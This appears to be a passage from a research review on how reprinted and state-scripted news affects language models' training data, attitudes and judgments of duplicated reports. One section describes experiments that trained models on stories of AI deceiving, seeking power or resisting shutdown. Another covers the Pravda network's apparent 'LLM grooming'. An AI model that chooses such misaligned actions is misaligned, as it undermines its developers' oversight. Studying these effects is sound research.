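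Ceron and colleagues then compared the positions in the documents with the models' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration, social welfare, and law and order. They measured the models' positions using 239 statements from voting guides in seven European countries. They put each statement in six forms, combined each form with twelve instructions, and collected 30 answers to every combination, or 2,160 per statement. This protects against accidents of wording much better than the political compass experiment did.

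The correlation between a dataset's positions and its model's positions averaged 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. It was 0.92 for Olmo 3's base model (the model before post-training) and its main corpus. For Pythia it was 0.66, which was not statistically significant, partly because Pythia gave many invalid answers.

These correlations are high, but each is based on only eight points, one per issue. The pretraining corpora also correlate closely with one another, at 0.96 on average, so Olmo 3's positions would probably match Falcon2's corpus almost as well as its own. The comparison therefore can't show that the particular documents a model was trained on determined its opinions. Both the documents and the models might reflect opinions common in English writing on the web. That would still be an influence of training data, but it would give little reason to expect that training on a corpus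 with fewer reprints would produce different opinions.

The imbalance also differs by subject. *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) analyses 15 political topics in the web corpus C4. The corpus leaned left on social and cultural subjects such as abortion and gender equality, and was roughly balanced on economic ones. The study found evidence that such leanings pass into models, both from an observational correlation between the corpus and models' answers and from an experiment that trained models further on slanted text. Neither separated a widely copied opinion from one that many people had expressed independently.

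### Stories about how AI behaves

In the most informative experiment on values, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) tested whether a model behaves worse if its training text contains many accounts of AI behaving badly. They varied the share of text about AI behaviour and the slant of that text.

Researchers trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and about 550 billion tokens of text. The first trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed documents that discussed AI, around 9% of the pretraining data, and replaced them with other documents from the same corpus. The third and fourth trained on the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, which made up about 1% of all tokens. The third model's artificial documents described AI systems that deceived people, sought power or resisted being shut down, while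 the fourth's described AI systems that faced similar temptations but acted as their developers wanted.

The test had 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, meaning that it would serve an AI's own aims against the wishes of its developers. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the AI's own values. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers had generated documents about similar situations. They held back the other 1,503 to test whether any effect went beyond the situations in the documents. The models chose the misaligned action this often:

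| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The stories of good behaviour had a very large effect, even in situations that the artificial documents did not cover. The stories of bad behaviour had a small effect on the matching questions and none on the others. One plausible reason is that the web already contains so many accounts of dangerous AI that another 1% adds little. The drop after removing discussion of AI is consistent with this explanation. The good stories also discussed the tempting option and explained why the AI rejected it, which ordinary text about AI may rarely do.

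Of the effects found in these experiments, this one comes closest to a value as defined for news. It appeared across many subjects and eight versions of each prompt, and it extended to choices between actions. But each choice was between two written options in a single exchange, and picking the better-sounding one is much easier than behaving well during a long task. The researchers did only one training run for each version of the corpus, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

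The documents resemble heavily rewritten stories more than reprints. Each of the 2,671 questions had about 2,800 documents of each slant, in forms that included news articles, research papers, lectures and science fiction. A model was therefore trained on thousands of differently worded accounts of the same situation, all with the same kind of ending. Nobody tested whether 2,800 exact copies of one story would have had as large an effect. The results on wording and genre give some reason to think the effect would have been smaller.

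The amount of added text was also far larger than any single news story or press release could supply. One per cent of a corpus the size of FineWeb would be 150 billion tokens. A habit shared by much of the news could plausibly reach that scale. Less text might be needed if it appears at the right point in training, as with memorization. Tice and colleagues found a larger effect when they added about a tenth as many artificial tokens, all near the end of training, than when they spread the full amount over the whole run.

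The effect may not carry over to subjects other than AI. The test prompts identified the model as an AI, and the documents described how AIs act, so the model could use the documents as a description of its own role. A story about a mayor or a drug company doesn't describe that role. Training on many favourable stories about the Velden council might teach the model how news articles describe the council without affecting the advice it gives to a resident who wants to sue.

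Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, provide some indirect evidence on the effect of repeated viewpoints. They trained ten existing models on sets of short replies and varied the belief that the replies expressed, such as the belief of being incapable. Each model's answers to other kinds of questions moved towards that belief by 14 to 24 percentage points. The effect was smaller but did not disappear when the same sentences were presented as somebody else's thoughts, which is closer to how a news report quotes people.

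### What survives post-training

A leaning in a base model matters to users only if it survives post-training. Olmo 3's developers published its intermediate versions and the data for each stage, so researchers can compare the model before and after post-training. Ceron and colleagues found that the base model leaned the same way as the finished assistant on the eight policy issues, though the assistant's positions were mostly stronger.

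The comparison can't show whether the model's left leaning survived from pretraining, because post-training could have taught the same positions again. In the post-training examples of good answers, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.3 to 1, compared with about 1.8 to 1 in the main pretraining corpus.

Tice and colleagues avoided this problem by post-training all four of their models identically, on about two million example conversations and then 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model whose earlier training included stories of well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model whose earlier training used only ordinary web text. The difference must have come from the earlier training, apart from any chance variation, since each model was trained only once.

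The model trained on stories of misaligned AI throughout pretraining, by contrast, started out worse than the one trained on ordinary text but chose misaligned actions less often after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that clear examples of bad behaviour may have made it easier for post-training to suppress that behaviour. Some of the harm persisted when they added such stories only late in training. An influence from pretraining can therefore survive, fade or reverse, and testing only the base model won't show which will happen.

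How much of the gap persists may also depend on what post-training covers. The safety examples in this experiment were mostly about refusing dangerous or abusive requests and had little to do with deception or power-seeking. Examples aimed at those behaviours might have narrowed the gap further. Developers of the best-known commercial assistants use longer and more varied post-training, which Tice and colleagues could not reproduce. But few developers are likely to write training examples about how much an assistant should trust a police statement or a company's press release. If reprinted news creates a leaning of that kind, it might survive because nothing in post-training addresses it.

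## State-scripted news and the answers chatbots give

The Chinese government writes news articles and makes newspapers print them, so the same account can appear in dozens of papers on the same day. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies of how this text affects language models. The studies measure how much of it a training corpus contains, whether commercial models have memorized it, and how favourably models answer questions about governments. Those answers are evidence about the models' attitudes, but the studies don't test for values, and none varies the number of reprints.

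### From a directive to a web page

The Chinese Communist Party's Publicity Department, or another central body, supplies an article and directs newspapers to publish it. Newspapers often make light changes, but they can't refuse to run the article, whereas they could refuse a news agency's story. *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping* (Waight, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) identified these scripted articles from traces that the government leaves when it intervenes. On 90% of days from 2012 to 2022, the vast majority of party newspapers carried some scripted material.

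*Speaking with One Voice*, a Stanford research brief on the same study, adds that scripts made up more than half of all articles during sensitive political events. Their share of front pages rose from 7% in 2012 to 20% in 2021, and newspapers increasingly printed them word for word. More than 60% of the scripted material was about politics and nationalism, and about 20% was about crime and crises.

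Scripted news also appears online, where it made up about 10% of the articles on the homepage of Sina.com, a popular news portal, between 2012 and 2019. Chinese regulators publish a list of approved news sources, which China Media Project describes as a way to curb the sharing of reports from outlets without close party and government ties. Websites that keep to the list have fewer independent reports to choose from. According to research reviewed in *From platform carnival to official discourse*, a story that starts on a small portal can quickly spread across the whole network once major portals repost it.

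For their work on language models, Waight and colleagues started with 530,694 scripted articles found among about 10 million from party and commercial newspapers. They had 423,134 left after removing duplicates and cleaning the data. They then added almost 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that openly teaches President Xi Jinping's political thought, and called the combined collection state-coordinated media.

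### Passages that survive deduplication

The first study searched for this material in CulturaX, a public multilingual corpus built from Common Crawl. Its developers had already deduplicated the corpus, but more than 3.1 million of its 189 million Chinese documents (1.64%) still shared long stretches of wording with state-coordinated articles. That is about five documents for every distinct article in the collection, although the matches are unlikely to be spread evenly.

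Between 3.3% and 24% of documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions had a match, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at around the overall rate of 1.64%. A model trained on this corpus would therefore get a much larger share of its Chinese text about party leaders from the state than of its Chinese text overall.

Most matching documents were not reprints of whole articles. When research assistants compared pairs of documents, they most often found no shared central subject, usually because the web page combined several unrelated items. This explains how so much copied text could remain after deduplication. Waight and colleagues counted two documents as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.2. If no five-word sequence repeats within either document, this measure is the number of five-word sequences they share divided by the square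 root of the product of their total sequence counts.

Suppose a scripted article has 400 sequences, and a company copies half of them onto a news page that has 1,000 sequences in all. The cosine similarity is 200/√(400 × 1,000), or about 0.32, which counts as a match. The Jaccard similarity, which MinHash estimates, is only 200/1,200, or about 0.17. With FineWeb's settings, the chance that MinHash would link the two documents is about 1 in 120,000. If a hundred companies each copied the same passage onto otherwise different pages, all hundred pages would probably stay in the corpus.

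The copies were also spread across many sites. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known Chinese government or news site, compared with 7.6% of all Chinese documents in the corpus. The site with the most matches, which belongs to the party's Beijing committee, had just 4,059. A biotechnology company's site had 1,892, and a machine manufacturer's had 1,571, as many as the site of the Central Committee's newspaper. The 12% figure is probably too low because the researchers' list of sites was incomplete, but a developer who excluded only official sites would still miss most of this text.

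Two research assistants checked the matching method by judging whether the overlap in a sample of pairs showed copying, either from each other or from a common source. For pairs that barely passed the threshold, one assistant found copying in 86% and the other in 95%. But a match doesn't show that a web page copied a particular newspaper article. Waight and colleagues think many matches come from standard official phrases that have spread across the Chinese internet, and that this is probably more common than direct publication of scripts.

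The researchers also found that documents matching state-coordinated text outnumbered those from Chinese Wikipedia's own site by about 41 to 1. This comparison counted pages that quoted a script wherever they appeared, but counted pages that quoted Wikipedia only if they were on Wikipedia's site. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's wording the same way they had searched for the scripts, the ratio fell to about 12 to 1. This is still a large difference, since the two collections of source text were similar in size.

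### What commercial models could recite

Companies might remove state media before training, so the second study tested whether commercial models had memorized it. Waight and colleagues selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were common in state-coordinated articles and distinctive of them. They gave models the first ten words of each phrase and compared the continuation with the real ending. They counted a continuation as a match if the number of character edits needed to turn it into the real ending was less than 40% of the longer text's length.

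Two Claude models and three GPT models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. They did at least as well on these as on common phrases from the rest of Chinese CulturaX. Many of those common phrases were website notices, such as a statement that reposting an article doesn't imply agreement with it.

To check whether official phrases are easy to guess without having seen them, the researchers counted the different ways each opening continued in a sample of CulturaX. Only 6% of the state-coordinated openings had a single continuation, compared with 44% of the comparison openings. The state phrases were harder to predict by this measure, so memorization is the better explanation.

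Short phrases might have reached the models through speeches or official documents, so the researchers also tested longer passages. They randomly chose three consecutive sentences from each of 6,499 articles based on scripts that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. Together, the five models reproduced 37 different passages closely enough to count as a match. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus all continued a 2015 report on an interest rate cut with the correct new rates. Claude Opus reproduced the most passages, but only 26, or 0.4% of those tested.

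These results make it very likely that the companies trained their models on some state-coordinated text. They don't show how much, because the researchers deliberately chose heavily repeated material. They also provide little evidence about the models' attitudes.

### Training a model on scripted articles

For the third study, Waight and colleagues changed the training text themselves. They continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model with very little Chinese in its original training data, on three separate collections:

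- scripted newspaper articles;
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length;
- general Chinese web text of similar length, after removing documents that overlapped with state-coordinated media.

The researchers trained a small set of added parameters on up to 64,000 examples from each collection, saving the model at intervals. They then trained every saved version to follow instructions, using the same few thousand examples, mostly in English. They asked each version 144 questions in Chinese about China, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer from a model not trained on the extra Chinese text.

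After training on 6,400 scripted examples, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. Training on other state-controlled news or general Chinese text also made its answers more favourable, but less so. The 80% figure doesn't measure how much more favourable the answers were, though some changed substantially. The original model said that China is an autocracy when asked, but after training on all 64,000 scripted examples, it called China a democratic country. The version trained on other state news also denied that China was an autocracy but described a hybrid system, and the version trained on general web text agreed with the original.

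Training on the scripted news also changed the model's answers in other languages, most strongly in traditional Chinese and Japanese and somewhat less in Korean. These languages share some written characters, and therefore tokens, with the simplified Chinese of the training text. The model's answers about other countries changed much less, so the training had not made it more positive about everything.

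The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and reached the same conclusions. The result also held when they trained fewer added parameters and when GPT-4o rated each answer on its own. When they translated the instruction examples into Chinese, the scripted articles had a smaller effect. Post-training in the language of the questions may therefore weaken the effect of news on a model, although the experiment used far less post-training than a commercial model receives.

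The experiment provides good evidence that scripted news can change a model's attitudes, but it probably exaggerates the size of the effect in ordinary pretraining. Waight and colleagues trained the model on the Chinese articles in one block at the end, and text seen late in training tends to have more influence. In commercial training, the articles would be mixed in with trillions of other tokens. Llama 2's original training data also contained little Chinese text to counter the new articles. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how closely their procedure resembles commercial training.

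### Slant, uniform phrasing and copies

Scripted articles had a larger effect than other state-controlled news on similar topics, but there are several possible reasons. The government may script coverage of the subjects on which it most wants praise, so the articles could be more slanted. They also use official phrases more consistently, which might make the phrases easier to learn. The scripted collection also contained several versions of the same texts, and this repetition may have increased the effect.

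The researchers had deduplicated both newspaper collections before training. But the 6,499 articles from widely printed scripts, about a sixth of the scripted collection, belonged to only 1,788 clusters of related text, so the model read between three and four versions of each on average. The other newspaper articles presumably included fewer such clusters, since no directive required papers to print them. The researchers also matched topics loosely, using categories as broad as business and finance, so the two collections didn't cover the same events.

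The number of examples varied from 6,400 to 64,000, but the larger sets added different articles rather than more copies of the same ones, so this doesn't test repetition either. To isolate the effect of reprints, researchers would need to train one model on a single version of each script and another on thirty versions, with other text making up the difference. A third model could train on thirty rewrites with the same slant. If the models gave equally favourable answers, slant would be a better explanation than repetition.

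The results show that training can change a model's answers without hundreds of exact copies of each article. The partisan-news experiments by Feng and colleagues also suggest this, since they changed models' positions by changing the slant of the text.

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a large amount of text, phrases its main ideas consistently, and uses a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mostly in one country. This seems plausible, and it would apply to institutions other than governments. Their smaller study of official vaccine schedules, a first test of this, also suggested that such institutions can influence models. But the Llama experiment doesn't separate the effect of the amount of text from the effect of consistent wording, and deduplication would mainly reduce the amount.

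### The same question in Chinese and English

The effect on Llama was strongest in Chinese, so commercial models trained on similar text might also describe China more favourably in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. They translated each answer into the other language so that people comparing a pair could read both in one language without knowing which had been translated.

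Nine research assistants, all fluent in Chinese, judged the answer originally in Chinese to be more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons about China. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance, although the assistants strongly preferred the Chinese answer for some of these questions and the English answer for others.

The researchers then used language models as judges to compare more systems on a larger set of questions:

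| Model | Chinese answers judged more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

Within each company's pair, the larger model showed the larger difference. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but they showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. Using human labels to correct for errors by the judging models barely changed the results.

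In the fifth study, the researchers replaced their own questions with real ones that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Of these, 822 came from conversations with ChatGPT and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Every model they tested was again more favourable in Chinese. In a sample of political requests in Chinese from the ChatGPT conversations, about 30% asked for information or opinions, and half asked for a piece of writing, such as a school essay or a work document. A slanted answer could therefore end up in text that other people read.

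The difference between languages has other possible causes. Chinese writing that no government scripted may also be more favourable to China than English writing is, and general Chinese web text did make Llama's answers more favourable. A company's post-training may work better in English, or treat political questions differently in each language. The results of the fourth and fifth studies are consistent with state media having influenced the models, but they can't show which documents were responsible or how many copies there were.

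### The influence of the developer

Developers can also change a model's attitudes directly. Waight and colleagues compared GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese company, and found DeepSeek's answer more favourable to China for 99% of the questions, in both languages. A difference so large and consistent across languages would be hard to explain by scripted news alone.

A model's attitudes don't simply follow the politics of the country where its developer is based. For *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025), Chang, Weener and colleagues asked DeepSeek, GPT-4o, Grok and the French model Mistral in March 2025 to rate world leaders and countries on a five-point scale. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin higher than the other models did. But it consistently rated the French president, Emmanuel Macron, above Xi, and the countries and regions it rated highest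 were Taiwan and Japan. Mistral didn't rate Macron higher than the other models did.

DeepSeek and GPT-4o both rated Xi and China more favourably in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek's preference for Xi was especially strong in simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, compared with the traditional script used in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau. This is consistent with an influence from mainland media, because the places that use each script have very different news. The evidence is imperfect, since training Llama on simplified text also affected its answers in traditional Chinese.

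*Do language models favor their home countries?* distinguishes bias in the training data from guardrails, the rules a developer adds to restrict a model's answers. DeepSeek's written reasoning sometimes shows signs of guardrails. When the researchers asked it to rate Xi, it wrote that it had to avoid commenting on his domestic policies. Its final answer declared firm support for his leadership in language much like an official slogan. The model could have learned this wording from reprinted news, but it may have used it because of post-training.

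The researchers also tested whether a model's attitude can alter its beliefs. They told DeepSeek and GPT-4o how favourably to regard a leader, then asked how far the models agreed with false statements about that leader. Both models agreed more with flattering falsehoods, such as a claim that Putin rides bears, when told to like the leader. The instructions had weaker and less consistent effects on agreement with unflattering falsehoods. These attitudes came from the prompt, so attitudes learned from news might have different effects.

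### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study looked for the same pattern outside China. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that each contain at least 70% of the world's speakers of their official language. Most writing in Turkmen, for example, probably comes from Turkmenistan, while Spanish writing comes from many countries with different media. They asked two GPT models and two Claude models about 134 questions on each country, in English and in the country's language, and compared the answers with that country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

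The less free a country's press, the more often the models described its government and institutions more favourably in the local language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, the two Claude models showed little difference between languages, while the GPT models tended to be less favourable in the local language. One explanation for the GPT result is that competing news outlets publish more criticism.

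To check whether some languages simply produce more positive answers, the researchers asked questions about China and the United States in the same languages. The relationship with local press freedom did not appear in those answers. The main pattern held with other measures of press freedom, and mostly held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language.

This is still a correlation across 37 countries, which differ in much more than press freedom. Governments that control the press also tend to restrict what people write elsewhere, so a model's training data may contain little criticism from any source. Waight and colleagues see censorship and coordinated publishing as two parts of the same influence, but they are different problems for a developer. Deduplication can remove extra copies of praise, but it can't restore criticism that nobody was allowed to publish.

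Companies had effectively retired the models in the paper by the time it appeared, so the researchers repeated the work on newer ones and described the results in a Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* (2026). They tested GPT-5.5 on 38 countries and again found more favourable local-language answers where the press was less free. They report that their findings also held when they added recent models from DeepSeek and Grok.

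In the original paper, Waight and colleagues note that companies could remove the difference between languages, for instance by translating every question into English before the model answers. Everyone would then get the same answer, and the paper's method would no longer detect the influence of whichever institutions had shaped the English text, even if that influence remained.

### State media in other languages

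China's state text is easy to trace because the researchers had a large collection of scripts. For most other countries, the best available measure is how many pages come from the state's own outlets. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* counts these in FineWeb and FineWeb2, using a database that classifies outlets by how much the government controls their editorial decisions. Its collection contains 118 million articles in 114 languages.

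State outlets supply a small share of English pages, between 0.2% and 0.6% in each crawl. Their share is much larger in some languages with less text online:

| Language | Pages from state media | Share of those pages from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
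| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

A large share of state media doesn't necessarily mean government slant, since the Norwegian and Māori pages come from editorially independent public broadcasters. State outlets supply almost the same share of the text in Belarusian and Nynorsk, so if models' answers favoured the government in Belarusian but not in Nynorsk, the amount of state-funded news alone could not explain the gap. Such a comparison would still have to allow for many other differences between the countries.

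In Chinese, pages from state outlets make up only 0.2% of the corpus, while 1.64% of documents in CulturaX matched state-coordinated text. The figures come from different corpora and aren't strictly comparable, but one would expect such a gap if most copies of state text are on websites that state outlets don't run. Counting pages by outlet probably underestimates the state's influence in other languages as well.

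In the English data, the share of state-media pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Part of the increase came in 2016, when the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled. Another part came in 2024, when many independent outlets began to block web crawlers. A corpus can therefore become more slanted even if controlled outlets publish no more than before. The percentages use 2025 classifications for every year, which count American government broadcasters as controlled after a recent reclassification. With 2022 classifications, the share still rises from 33% to 82%.

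A model can also learn mostly one side of a dispute because that side publishes much more. The researchers' sample for comparing Russian and Ukrainian coverage included 215,984 English articles from controlled Russian outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. On most topics concerning Crimea, the Russian outlets supplied 95% to 99% of the factual statements. They wrote that Crimea had "rejoined" Russia, while Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia had annexed it. Counting each article only once would barely change this balance, because the Russian outlets published many more separate articles.

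*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers filter Russian-language text for state propaganda. They use official lists of restricted Russian media sites and also filter by topic, because Russian law suppresses views that contradict the state's account of some subjects. The Chinese evidence supports going beyond a list of sites, since most of the matching text in CulturaX was on other sites. But filtering by topic could also remove the already scarce independent Russian reporting on the same events.

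## How models treat copies they read while answering

Many chatbots search the web before they answer. The search program puts the pages it finds into the prompt, the text a model reads before it replies. A reprinted story can therefore influence an answer even if the model never trained on it. Removing every reprint from the training data would not change what a search returns.

Copies in a prompt don't change the model's parameters and normally influence only that conversation, whereas copies in training do change the parameters and can affect later answers for every user. But the model can access all the copies in a prompt at once, often with the outlets' names, so it could in principle recognise ten articles as one agency story and count them once.

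Copies in training data and copies in a prompt can also interact. Some systems ask one model to judge whether news claims are true, then train another model only on the claims the judge accepts. If copies sway the judge, they change what the second model learns. Training may also make a prompt more persuasive. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) tested twelve models on subjects such as arithmetic and genetics, and found that a suggested answer had more influence when the model already gave it a higher probability. If this holds for news, a model that trained on many reprints of a claim will be easier to persuade when a search returns the claim again.

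### One report or three reprints

Metales and colleagues tested whether judges count copies as confirmations. They used 80 false claims about invented people, presented each claim in one or more short reports from invented outlets, and asked four models whether it was true. The share of false claims that each model accepted was:

| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
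|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical reprints | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Five identical reprints | 55% | 78% | 100% | 86% |
| Ten identical reprints | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three with different wording | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three reprints and a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

Without any report, the models accepted at most 1% of the claims. Two extra reprints had a very large effect on the two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly all the claims after one report, so copies could add little. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

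Accepting a claim after one report isn't necessarily a mistake, since most newspaper reports of somebody's birthplace are right. The models accepted true and false claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, because they had nothing to check either kind against. But a copy of a report shouldn't make a model more confident. Gemini 2.5 Pro may make this mistake more than the table suggests. When it could also answer "unsure", it accepted 11% of the false claims after one report and 59% after three reprints.

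Prior knowledge gave some protection against false claims. For false claims that contradicted well-known facts, three reprints raised phi4's acceptance from 7% to 24%. They raised its acceptance of genuine updates to known facts by almost as much, from 5% to 20%.

Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted fewer claims with ten reprints than with three, and it isn't clear why. To test whether the longer prompt caused the drop, the researchers placed three reprints among seven unrelated reports. Phi4 still accepted 93% of the claims, but Llama 3.2 accepted only 40%, so length could explain its drop. Some of phi4's answers to the ten-reprint prompts ran out of space before reaching a verdict. Excluding those answers, it accepted 61% of the claims, still well below 90%.

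### Outlets, labels and agency names

Further tests varied the outlets and what the prompt told the models about them. Llama 3.2 accepted 71% of the claims when the three reprints came from three outlets, but none when all three came from one. Phi4 accepted 62% when all three came from one outlet, which was between its rates for a single report and for three outlets. Llama 3.2 therefore responded to the number of outlets, and phi4 to both outlets and repetition. Counting outlets is a poor way to judge news claims, because a hundred outlets may run the same agency story.

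Gemini 2.5 Pro responded most strongly to information about where the reports came from. It accepted no claims when a note described the reports as reprints of one wire story, and 1% when a table listed the same original source for each. But it had accepted 64% of the claims after a single report, and three reprints from one source are at least as good evidence as one report. It also rejected the true claims when given the note. Metales and colleagues conclude that it treated the note as a warning instead of counting sources. A chatbot that behaved this way could reject accurate agency news because many papers had printed it.

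Falsely noting that the reprints were independent did not significantly raise any model's acceptance, and neither did attributing the reports to Reuters, AP and BBC News. When the text was identical, those names lowered phi4's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance, perhaps because three rival organisations rarely publish exactly the same words.

### Newer models

All four judges are small or date from 2025 or earlier. Later tests suggest some newer models handle copies much better, at least when the prompt explains how the reports are related.

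Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, wrote fictional scenarios in which a model had to choose between two accounts. They first repeated a report, then had a second speaker pass on the same observation, and finally gave the second speaker a separate observation. Each figure is the change in the model's choices from the previous step, in percentage points:

| Model | Report repeated | Second speaker, same observation | Second speaker, separate observation |
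|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 1 | 75 |
| Grok 4.3 | −3 | 7 | 35 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23 | −1 | 42 |

GPT-5.4 came closest to responding only to new evidence. For Claude Opus 4.7, the two steps that added no evidence together had as much effect as the separate observation. The negative figure for GPT-6 Sol appears to mean that repeating a report made the report less persuasive. These patterns also depend on the task. In another test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol almost ignored whether reports had separate origins and relied on the sources' past accuracy instead.

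*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) used puzzles to measure how much weight models gave to related reports. Each puzzle had a hidden yes-or-no answer and three reports from each of two sources. Every report had a 65% chance of being right. The prompt also stated how strongly the errors of reports from the same source were correlated, so the researchers could calculate the correct probability for every puzzle.

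At a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports from one source are worth 1.7 independent reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave them almost exactly that weight, while Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them about 2.6. At a correlation of 1, the second and third reports add nothing, but Haiku still counted the three as about 2.9 independent reports. Starting from even odds, a single report should raise the probability to 65%, whereas a weight of 2.9 raises it to about 86%.

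Opus and Sol reasoned before answering, but the researchers had turned reasoning off for Haiku, so the difference may not come from the models' size or training. A fourth model, GPT-6 Luna, also answered without reasoning and made the opposite error, giving the reports too little weight.

Telling models to count each source once did not reliably make them more accurate. When reports from one source had independent errors, Opus and Sol followed the instruction and discarded useful evidence. Their answers, which were almost exact without the instruction, then typically missed the correct probability by about 21 percentage points. The instruction did make Haiku more accurate when the reports were complete copies.

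In both studies, the prompts stated how the reports were related, which search results seldom do. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that nobody can always work out this relationship from the reports' claims and reliability alone. Suppose two reports, each 65% reliable, say that cracks closed the Velden bridge, and the odds were even beforehand. If one report copies the other, the probability of cracks is 65%. If they are independent, it is 0.65²/(0.65² + 0.35²), or about 78%. The claims and reliability are the same in both cases, so they cannot determine which probability is right. Real articles contain other clues, such as shared wording or an agency credit, but a thorough rewrite removes many of them.

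### Repetition and trusted sources

A model that reads copies of a news story often also reads a different account from another kind of source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two conflicting facts about an invented person, place or organisation, and attributed each fact to an invented source. They measured how much the sources changed the probability of each answer. Overall, the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations.

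Repetition reversed this order. When two social media users gave one answer and a government agency gave another, every model favoured the users if their identical information appeared twice. The second copy shifted the models' preference towards the users by 34 percentage points on average. When the information appeared once, with both users named above it, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favoured the government. Repeating the information from a single user shifted preference by 30 points, although this added no new source.

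Llama 3.2 responded to one user's repeated information in the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, but not to one outlet's repeated reports in the experiment by Metales and colleagues. The tasks may explain the difference. Schuster and colleagues made the models choose between two answers, and a slight influence can decide such a choice without making a model accept an isolated claim as true.

Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect but usually did not restore the original order. Further training worked better. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer whether or not information was repeated, and also gave it a prompt about credibility. Together, these reduced the effect of repetition by 78% in conflicts between government agencies and social media users.

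A consistent preference for official sources would be close to a value. But this experiment covered only factual questions, so it doesn't show whether the models would also favour officials when giving advice.

### Audits of the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. It is separate from the older Russian site Pravda.ru. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, estimates that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read them directly. One of the network's English sites, for example, had about 955 visitors a month. The nonprofit suspects that the network is meant to influence language models, a tactic it calls "LLM grooming".

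NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as though it were true, and as someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 34% repeated the false claim, 48% refuted it and 18% did neither. Fifty-six answers linked to the network's articles. President Volodymyr Zelensky never banned Donald Trump's app Truth Social, but six of the ten chatbots gave reasons when asked why he had.

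*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, found much lower rates. The researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each question four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% linked to the Pravda network. Most of the answers that linked to the network also said the claim was unverified or disputed, and just four used the links to support it.

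The methods explain much of the gap:

- Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts assumed the false claim or tried to elicit it, while Alyukov and colleagues asked neutral yes-or-no questions.
- NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it advised caution about the claim.
- Three of the 13 questions in the later study concerned famous claims that major news outlets had already refuted.

The chatbots also differed, and NewsGuard did not publish separate results for each one. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not releasing all its prompts. Their own sample of 416 answers repeats the same few questions, so it is narrower than its size suggests. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 answers with Pravda links, and all 28 came from four questions.

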